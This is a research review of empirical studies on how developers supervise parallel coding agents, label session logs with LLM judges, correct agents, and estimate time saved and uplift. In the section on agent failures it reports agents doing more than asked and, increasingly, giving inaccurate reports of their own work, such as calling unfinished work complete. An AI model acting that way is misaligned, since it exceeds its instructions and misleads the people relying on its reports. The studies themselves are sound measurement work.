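For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Participants consistently said they started extra sessions because they were waiting for the first one. On average, they estimated that 45.3% of their coding used parallel sessions, 48.6% used a single session and 6.1% used no AI. Running three sessions at a time was most common. Each person's maximum ranged from three to eight, except for one participant who described sending small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

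Participants' waiting time filled up with work on other agents. One participant with five or six agents running described being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another couldn't remember what they had asked for in the first window by the time they got back to it. Participants also found agents that had stopped to ask a question some time earlier without anyone noticing. In a log, an unnoticed question appears as a gap that begins when the agent asks it. Typing in other sessions during the gap suggests that the person was busy rather than away.

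Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a summary of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, most fairly new to parallel work. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
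|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Throughput rose by 63%, while the peak number of agents rose by about 41%. The extra agents may therefore explain only part of the gain. Better planning and quicker responses to stalled agents could account for some of the rest. Participants' feeling of control did not change by a statistically significant amount, and they reported no more success at redirecting agents.

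The trial also left out much of the handling time that limits how many agents a person can supervise, because participants did not have to review code or merge changes. The result is good evidence that a tool can reduce the effort of keeping track of agents, but it doesn't show that people could supervise an extra agent if they had to check its work properly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding, and 59% said the same of reviewing code they had not written.

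### Using language models to label the activity

A total of active minutes doesn't show what the person was doing. Researchers can find out by giving the log to an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores sessions in place of a human rater. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues wrote a codebook for each kind of label, had people label a sample and checked how closely the labellers agreed. They then tried several models, each with differently worded instructions, and compared the models' labels with experts' labels. They used the best combination of model and instructions to label the whole dataset.

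The judge's accuracy depends partly on how much of the log it receives. Baumann and colleagues gave it only the text of a prompt when it labelled the prompt's purpose, such as debugging or writing tests, but included the earlier conversation when it judged whether the user was objecting. "Run it again" could be a routine request or a complaint, and the judge can't tell which from the words alone.

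Raw agreement between raters can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 100 of 1,000 prompts as corrections and disagree about 100 prompts. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds good, but two people who handed out the same number of labels at random would agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, allows for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

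Here it is 1 − 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

Qiao and colleagues used three models from different companies to label 380 prompts and kept a label when at least two agreed. Where agreement was low, the researchers reviewed the disputed cases, rewrote the definitions and had the models start again, until every label reached an alpha of at least 0.80. The final definitions were therefore clear enough for the three models to apply consistently, but a human expert might still disagree with the labels, since the models could share a mistake. The researchers also measured agreement on the same prompts they had used to improve the definitions, and they say the method needs testing on new data.

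Some judgements are hard for any rater because the log lacks the necessary evidence. METR told its judge to treat a request as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaint. Users also move on when they give up, and METR did not separately check how well the judge distinguished success from failure.

Requests to check work pose a similar problem. One participant in Qiao and colleagues' study asked the agent to verify something in 29.5% of prompts but rarely reviewed its output. That person passed 112 of 136 tests and could not explain the solution. Counting those prompts as human review would greatly overstate how much this person reviewed. The two groups that asked for the most checks also spent the least time running tests from the command line, although ten people are too few to show whether that holds generally.

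Labelling each window by the message inside it would also repeat the problem with the CUPS rule, which counts review time as part of the typing that follows. On the invented morning, a judge might label the 9:52 message as a correction, but the researcher had spent the eight minutes before it reviewing.

### What code editors record

Telemetry from a programmer's code editor (IDE) can show some of what the person does between messages, because it logs actions such as typing and deleting whether or not they are talking to an agent. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 151.9 million such events, collected over two years from 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant. The AI users wrote more code, deleted more and switched context more often.

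In a separate survey, 62 developers reported higher productivity but little change in anything else. Their answers differ from the logs, but the survey and the logs cover different people, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own habits. It suggests that analysts shouldn't rely on self-reports for things like switching between tasks, which people may not notice.

Editor logs miss a lot too. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite an earlier study, from before AI assistants were common, in which developers interacted with the editor for only 25% of their time. Their own analysis groups events by month, which suits long-term trends but is too coarse to explain a 20-minute gap. An analyst would have to match the editor's events to the agent's log minute by minute to do that. On the invented morning, this could recover the researcher's reading in the editor, but it would still miss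 the last 19 minutes on the website.

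## What people still supply: specification, correction and research judgement

A person could spend five minutes of active time choosing the next experiment or telling an agent for the third time not to change a file. Prompts help distinguish these contributions, and several groups have classified prompts on a large scale.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers the largest collection, about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The public collections are much smaller. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 74,998 messages that developers sent to Cursor or GitHub Copilot from inside a code editor. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies misalignment, meaning cases where an agent's work departs from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objects in the chat.

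| Collection | Sample | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, October 2025 to April 2026 | Interactive use of one company's tool; no view of what happened to the work afterwards |
| Baumann and colleagues, SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, January to September 2026 | Early adopters who publish their logs; 16% of sessions come from the logging tool's own project |
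| Tang and colleagues, *Programming by Chat* | 11,579 sessions from 899 developers, September 2024 to March 2026 | Mostly small personal projects; two thirds have a single contributor |
| Tang and colleagues, misalignment study | 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, September 2024 to April 2026 | Only problems that the developer complained about in the chat |

The three public collections overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The misalignment study includes 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat, and its other sessions come from the same chat-export tool as *Programming by Chat*. All four collections also consist mostly of ordinary software work, so they are much more informative about how people direct agents than about how people direct research.

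### Who decides what

Anthropic found that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in their sessions with Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions cover choices such as which files to change and which commands to run. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude.

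These percentages are shares of decisions, not of time or importance. A person who makes 7 of 10 planning decisions and 8 of 40 execution decisions has made 30% of them overall, but one of the seven may have been to drop a whole line of work, which could matter more than all 40 choices of file and command. The count also starts at the first prompt, so it omits the decision to work on the problem at all. The 70% figure for planning is therefore probably too low for research.

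People who leave more of the planning to Claude also check in less often. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

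| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled sessions that end in failure with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means that the judge thought the person had achieved their aim and found at least one concrete sign of it, such as a commit or passing tests. Most of the gain in verified success comes between novice and intermediate. Knowing the problem seems to help more than knowing how to code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

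This link may be partly circular, however, because the expertise ratings come from the same transcripts as the success ratings, and a person whose session is going well has fewer occasions to look confused. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group, but that does not remove this problem.

The raw figures also overstate how much more Claude does for experts. A typical expert prompt set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a typical novice prompt. With controls for the work, the month, the person's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale adds 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with raw ratios of 2.4 and 5.3.

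### How often people push back

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, people interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts. On another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken, so they objected about half the time. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and it was much the same whether the agent wrote all of the code or none of it.

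"About half" is a rough figure. Baumann and colleagues checked their labelling model against expert labels on 100 prompts, and it correctly distinguished pushback from other prompts 79% of the time. If the same error rate holds for the whole dataset, the true rate of pushback is about 25% if every error is a false alarm and about 67% if every error is a miss. The model's instructions also favoured the pushback label in doubtful cases if a prompt contained words such as "broken" or "wrong", which developers also use about code the agent never touched.

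The misalignment study counts episodes much more strictly. A language model extracted possible episodes from each session, and a second pass kept only those that the quoted messages supported, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Sessions with command-line agents, about 70% of which come from SWE-chat, had roughly one episode for every 20 user turns, compared with one for every seven or eight in code editors.

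Two research teams working from partly the same logs arrived at rates of one in two and one in 20. They counted different units, and one episode can take several prompts to sort out. The stricter method also misses some real cases. Even so, the gap is wide enough that much of what SWE-chat counts as pushback is probably the ordinary back-and-forth of getting something right.

The share of agent-written code that people keep is another measure, and it does not depend on a language model's labels. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. The figure was 44.3% in the April release, but the dataset has since more than tripled and its mix of agents has changed, so the rise is not reliable evidence of improvement. People deleted about 30% of all agent-written lines before committing, which accounts for most of the lines that never reached a commit. Baumann and colleagues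 checked 100 of these deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the deleted code had not returned in any form.

Developers may delete a line that wasn't a mistake because it belonged to a throwaway script, or to a first version that showed them what they really wanted. Keeping a line is also weak evidence of approval. The survival rate was higher (65%) in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, but an automated scanner flagged almost four times as many new security problems per line in those commits as in code that people wrote themselves. Developers in those sessions may have kept more code because they checked it less closely.

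### Agent failures and changes of mind

A better agent would make some corrections unnecessary but not others. In one episode from the misalignment study, a developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. A better agent would have followed the instruction. But if someone sees a finished chart and realises that they should have plotted something else, the agent did nothing wrong, because the person needed to see the chart to find out what they wanted. Many corrections fall between these two cases, because the person had a preference all along but never stated it.

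SWE-chat's labels combine all of these. The instructions for the "correction" label give both "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests" as examples. Reading the 50% figure as a failure rate therefore counts users' changes of mind as agent failures.

The misalignment study does separate causes, and an episode can have more than one:

| Cause of the episode | Share |
|---|---|
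| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The log does not show the cause | 26.9% |
| The request was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before it had gathered enough information | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the person asked | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.3% |
| The agent's usual habits overrode an explicit constraint | 2.4% |

Incomplete requests account for about one breakdown in six. One developer asked for pagination and meant separate pages, but the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. Failures by the agent are far more common in the table, partly because the study's definition of a breakdown excludes cases where a person changes their mind and asks for something different. The cause labels are also among the study's least reliable. Two researchers agreed on them 65% of the time, and the model matched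 their final labels 72% of the time.

*Programming by Chat* shows more clearly how people work out what they want. Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new, while 24.8% adjusted existing code and 7.2% redirected the AI when its output ran but wasn't what the developer wanted. Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones and included much more setup. Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive specification, in which developers state part of what they want, look at the result and refine the request. Corrections and bug reports often introduced constraints that nobody had mentioned before.

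The study does not count how many adjustments were discoveries. In a log, a report of a failed fix ("Nope, still gray") and a change of course ("Can we convert back to cmdliner?", a request to return to a software library) both look like routine follow-ups. Most of the projects were personal or at an early stage, with a median of 15 commits over four active days, so discovery may be more common in this sample than in established software teams. Research may be closer to these projects in this respect, since researchers often cannot describe the result they are looking for.

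Complete changes of goal seem to be rare. SWE-chat's labelling model classed people as "mind changers" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but precisely corrects how the agent pursues it. People also catch some problems before any code exists, when changing the specification takes little rework. In 14.7% of the turns that a person interrupted, the agent's last action was to finish its plan and move on to the work, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

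Replaying the same task with several agents separates the two kinds of correction more clearly. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions and had a language model play the original user. The simulated user is given the original user's goals and sends a message only when the agent's progress calls for it. The researchers counted each message that said the work was wrong or incomplete, counted each hint as a fifth of such a message, and excluded new requirements.

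The weakest of the seven agents, MiniMax-2.7, solved 40% of the tasks and needed an average of 2.17 corrections per task. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 63% and needed 1.38, about a third fewer. This difference comes mostly from the agents, because the user's wishes stayed the same. The test cannot show whether better agents also reduce discovery, because the simulated user's wishes come from a finished session and it has nothing left to discover. The selection of 109 tasks from 11,260 sessions also favoured clear goals.

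Agents are also failing less often in real use. In the misalignment study, episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of episodes involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank, while the share involving broken constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work grew. A failing test can expose faulty code without anyone's help, but someone has to remember the request and check the result against it to notice that an agent ignored a constraint or called unfinished work complete. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself.

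In what looks like a similar trend, Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. But these sessions include repairs to code that people wrote, and the share would have fallen just as much if the number of fixing sessions had stayed constant while all other sessions slightly more than doubled. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%, and operating software from 14% to 21%. Each session also gets only one label, so debugging in a session that mainly built something new does not count as fixing.

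### Judgement on open-ended problems

Researchers rely on research judgement, or "taste", when a decision has no obvious right answer. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides it into strategic taste (picking the problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). The evidence of AI ability is stronger for tactical taste.

Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. On their most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know beforehand what a good answer would be, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Work on the crashing training jobs was one of these tasks. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

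This definition can count a good session as a failure, if a researcher learns something halfway through and redirects the agent, or a flawed one as a success, if nobody notices a mistake. The tasks can also change as staff learn what Claude handles well and give it more of that work. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a rise of 50 points in six months, which also fits with Anthropic's report that staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less for a year.

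The 76% is not comparable with the rate of verified success among Claude Code users in general, which was much lower, at most about a third at any level of expertise. Verified success requires hard evidence in the log, while the internal measure relies on the judge's reading. Anthropic's engineers are also unusually practised users.

An April 2026 project by Anthropic shows how little a person may need to supply once the goal is fixed. A group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

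People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. Because the agents had a score to raise and could easily make many attempts, they could make up for mediocre guesses by testing more of them. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that the specification was incomplete, because the rubric did not capture everything the researchers cared about.

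### Anthropic's next-step test

The next-step test evaluates single decisions. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models then proposed a next step, given only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

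| Moments tested | Model | Model's step judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 129 detours | Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025 | 51% |
| 129 detours | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 64% |
| 127 moments where the researcher chose well | Several models | About 20% |

The 64% result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher 64% of the time. Someone who reviews only a chess player's blunders can often suggest a better move without being the better player. Anthropic makes the same point and describes the researcher's choice as a reference point for comparing models.

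The results for strong moments show how much the selection matters. Suppose that a share w of a researcher's decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moments. If Mythos Preview wins 20% of the strong ones, it wins this share overall:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

The model would win more than half the time only if w, the share of the researcher's decisions that are detours, were above 0.68. If one in five decisions were detours, the model would win about 29% of the time. Nobody has published a value for w, and most decisions probably fall somewhere between the two groups.

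Luck also affects the comparison, because a sensible step can fail and a careless one can succeed. Choosing moments by how they turned out counts bad luck against the researcher in the first group and good luck in their favour in the second. So 64% is probably too high, and 20% too low, as estimates of who would choose better with the information available at the time. The judge makes this worse because it is given the outcome of the researcher's step but has to predict the outcome of the model's.

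The comparison between models is more reliable, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. Mythos Preview won about 83 of them and Opus 4.5 about 66. Treating the two results as separate samples gives an improvement of 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 25. Tactical judgement probably improved over those five months, but the test is too small to show by how much. The judge also does not seem to prefer Claude's suggestions automatically, since it would then have chosen them more often at the strong moments.

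A model that does well on detours could provide a useful second opinion even if the researcher chooses better on average. But nobody labels detours in advance, so the researcher would need judgement to recognise when the model's suggestion was better than their own.

### Choosing between research proposals

Strategic taste is harder to test because a poor choice of project may take months to show. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experienced researchers' opinions as the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were highly confident in their ratings.

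The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. That result also likely reflects some luck, because it is the highest of many scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at agentic work at the time, scored near chance.

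Part of the problem may be that the models judge proposals by a different criterion from the one the researchers intended. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals respond to the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If those pairs are part of the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. A consistent mistake might be easier to train away than a general lack of judgement.

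The human figure should also be read with caution, because estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% for ratings that they had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and to 77% on the final pairs, which also had the two-point gap. Two experienced researchers could easily choose differently on a typical pair of proposals, though people may still make the strategic choices at AI laboratories. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

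A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 enough time. By the commenter's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web. If so, *TASTE* measures first impressions, and a team about to commit months of work would presumably examine proposals more carefully.

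The test counts an answer as correct when it agrees with researchers, and more time would not change that. A model that saw a flaw they had all missed would lose points for it. The next-step test at least uses what happened afterwards, but only for the step the researcher took. To find out which of two proposals was better, someone would have to carry out both.

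## Time saved, work substituted and value gained

To calculate how much an agent sped up a task, an analyst also needs to know how much human time the task took with AI and how much it would have taken without. The interaction log gives a rough figure for the time with AI, but it can't show the time without AI because the person never did the task by hand.

Randomised trials can compare work done with and without AI, but in METR's second trial a growing number of developers refused to do half their work without it. Many newer estimates therefore rely on language models or the workers themselves to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

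### METR's estimate from staff transcripts

METR's study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, calculates a time savings factor for each person on each day:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / human time with AI

METR measured human time by counting the ten-minute windows that contained a typed message. To estimate the time the work would have taken without AI, it used two language models. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then classified the user's requests as successes or failures and estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output.

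METR told the judge to ignore work that exists only because of the agent. The judge assigns zero minutes to failed or abandoned requests and to time spent configuring agents. If the agent introduces a bug and then fixes it, the fix doesn't count either. Without these rules, an agent that made and fixed many mistakes would appear to save more time than one that made few.

To check the judge, METR collected 34 human estimates of task time. Four staff members made estimates for 26 of their own transcripts, and one made eight more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The judge was typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimates. Its estimates had a log-scale correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, so it was good at telling long tasks from short ones. But doubling every estimate would not change that correlation, and the judge gave a longer time than the person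 in most of the 34 cases. The human estimates are also guesses, since nobody redid the tasks by hand.

| Person | Time savings factor | Average main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Factor × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.32 | 11.3 | 132 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.52 | 4.1 | 26 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.40 | 3.9 | 20 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 8 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.19 | 3.0 | 10 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2 | 10 |
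| G | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 3 |

Allowing for variation between days, the factors range from about 1.5 to about 13. The last column multiplies two averages, so it only roughly estimates the hours of unaided engineering the judge credited to each person per day. For A, the estimate is more than 16 eight-hour working days of engineering per day.

People who had more agents running tended to have higher factors. This link depends heavily on A, B and C. Among D, E and F the order is reversed, although the differences are small. Part of the link comes from how the ratio is calculated, because sessions can share a window, and a second session then adds its output to the numerator but often adds nothing to the denominator. The saving is still real if someone needed that output.

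A's working habits may matter as much as the number of agents. A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours or more. People with large, clearly defined tasks can run more agents and save more time on each one, so METR does not claim that concurrency caused the higher factors. However, it suspects that its first trial understated what AI can do, because its developers worked on one task at a time.

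### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR believes its staff's true productivity gain was substantially lower than the time savings factor, partly because the judge was probably too generous. It tended to count a session as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone retried a failed job in a new session. Its estimates were based on a general software engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner.

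For a few days, several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of the day. Each estimate was lower than the judge's figure for that person. These estimates deserve some weight because the developers in METR's first trial had instead overestimated how much AI helped them. But METR's staff knew about that result and may have lowered their own estimates because of it.

A larger problem is task substitution, in which people do different work once AI makes some tasks quicker. In an internal Anthropic survey, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. One METR staff member said the same of 3.5 out of eight code changes, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI.

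Suppose someone spends ten hours with agents and the judge correctly estimates that the output would have taken 50 hours by hand, a factor of 5. If 47% of those 50 hours is work the person would never have done by hand, the agents replaced only the other 26.5 hours. The gain is then 2.65 times if the extra work is worthless and 5 times if each hour of it is worth as much as an hour of the rest. The log isn't enough to determine where in that range the actual gain falls.

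The most extreme session in the study had a factor of 196. A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 knowledge-graph tools against a specification, and the judge estimated that the job would take 785 minutes by hand. That implies about four minutes of human time, which is hardly enough to read a comparison of 23 tools properly. Without AI, an engineer might have tried three of the tools and picked one instead of evaluating all 23.

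The bound is soft because the log covers only Claude Code. Someone could in principle gain even more from AI in other work, such as writing with a chatbot, although METR thought this unlikely for these seven people.

### Epoch AI's estimate from merged code

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to look only at code that a project accepted. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request (a set of changes accepted into the project) without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved parts of the change, and then added up each person's hours for each day.

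| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q2 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025 Q3 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025 Q4 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026 Q1 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026 Q2 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI had no record of how long people worked, so this is not a time savings factor. The 24-hour threshold partly makes up for that, since nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day. The 2.0% in the first row represents only two days, so the third quarter of 2025 is a better starting point.

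From then on, the share of 24-hour days rose almost twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8.2%, but that is about what one would expect if the estimated work on busy days had only slightly more than doubled. If every contributor-day's estimate had exactly doubled, the days that used to reach 12 hours would now reach 24, and the share would have risen to 7.1%.

Even that rests on uncertain estimates. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI did not check the models' estimates against human ones. Someone who worked for a week and saved everything on Friday would also appear to have done the whole week's work in one day. Epoch AI treats its result as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

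Two of METR's seven staff averaged more than 24 hours by the rough calculation above, while fewer than one in ten Codex contributor-days reached that level. The two studies covered different people and work, and they also counted different things. METR's judge credited anything the user seemed to accept, including private tools, while Epoch AI counted only code merged into a shared project.

### Three kinds of uplift

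Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's useful output, and its size depends on which tasks the analyst compares. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR calls the mix of tasks a person would do without AI the "old tasks", and the mix they choose once AI is available the "new tasks". New tasks needn't involve AI. METR then defines three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
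- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value a person produces with AI, divided by the value they would produce in the same time without it.

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now does four documents and eight pull requests. The original eight tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new set of 12 tasks would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. If value is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

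Uplift in value falls between the other two, both here and more generally. Suppose a person works T hours and produces value V₀ without AI and V₁ with it. Suppose also that doing twice as much of everything would double the value, and that the person always chooses the most valuable mix of tasks they have time for.

Let L be the uplift on old tasks. With AI, the old tasks take T / L hours, so in T hours the person could do L times as many of them and produce L × V₀. The mix of tasks they choose must be worth at least as much, so V₁ ≥ L × V₀, and the uplift in value is at least L.

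Now let N be the uplift on new tasks. Without AI, the new tasks would take N × T hours, so in T hours the person could have done one Nth of them, worth V₁ / N. They chose the old tasks instead, so V₀ ≥ V₁ / N, and the uplift in value is at most N. Putting the two together:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the formal version and traces it to an older result about the cost of living. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation, because people buy different things after prices change.

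The two limits can be far apart. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the same engineer's uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. This order may not hold when people misjudge where AI helps. Someone who moves half their day to tasks that feel faster with AI but aren't may produce less than if they had kept their old routine.

METR's time savings factor is closest to uplift on new tasks, but it covers only tasks people gave to Claude Code. METR's randomised trials probably measure something between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones, because AI already influenced what seemed worth doing when the developers chose their tasks.

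Starting from a list of old tasks doesn't always avoid the problem. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speedup, which gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18. The tasks come from a standard list of occupations, but the speedup is based on what people asked Claude to do. A secretary may ask Claude to write the memos it handles well and still write the difficult ones by hand. The speedup for memo writing as a whole would then be less than fivefold.

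### A tool nobody would have built by hand

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that a person does only because AI has made it quick. For example, a hypothetical researcher who works 40 hours a week would find a dashboard for browsing old experiments useful. Building it would take 40 hours by hand but two with an agent, a 20-fold speedup. The dashboard is worth as much to the project as three hours of ordinary research, so the researcher would build it with an agent but never by hand. In this simplified example, AI doesn't speed up any other work.

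The last column shows the same researcher after spending half the week on ten such tools. They are worth 2.5 hours each on average, because the researcher starts with the most useful ones.

| | Without AI | One dashboard | Ten tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of ordinary research | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| Hours building tools with an agent | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Value, in hours of ordinary research | 40 | 41 | 45 |
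| Hours the same work would take by hand | 40 | 78 | 420 |
| Uplift on old tasks | n/a | 1 | 1 |
| Uplift in value | n/a | 1.025 | 1.125 |
| Uplift on new tasks | n/a | 1.95 | 10.5 |
| Time savings factor from the agent's log | n/a | 20 | 20 |

The factor of 20 is correct in both weeks, but it does not measure the increase in research done, which was 2.5% in one week and 12.5% in the other.

Knowing what people chose not to build earlier can narrow the range. If last year's agent would have cut the dashboard to five hours of work and the researcher still didn't build it, the dashboard was worth less than five hours of their time. The uplift in value for the one-dashboard week is then at most 43 / 40, or 1.075, well below the 1.95 on new tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill reason similarly about personal apps, which one of them began building once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from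 a single request. Earlier tools had already reduced the effort of building such apps, but not enough to make them worth building, so the apps can't have been very valuable.

Kwa (2026) describes similar work at METR, including a web page for watching long agent runs and a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. He also estimates the minimum value of such work. People at METR mostly get less than a 25-fold speedup on it. Someone who spends an hour on it presumably thinks the result is worth at least an hour of ordinary work, so each hour the work would have taken by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour.

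These arguments assume that people can tell in advance what a task is worth. Kwa also lists redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. This is probably a waste of time in most cases, but it could be the most valuable work of the month if it reveals that the main result is wrong.

### What workers report

People can judge all of their work, including the parts that logs don't record. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. According to itmania.ro, a Romanian technology site, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic cautioned that such estimates may be too high.

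At about the same time, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, with one question about speed and three about value. For speed, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For two of the value questions, they estimated how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

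| | Anthropic's poll | METR's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 130 research staff | 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and others |
| Tools | Mythos Preview | Any AI tools; half regularly used Claude Code |
| Median estimate | Output: 4 times | Speed: 3 times; value: 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question |

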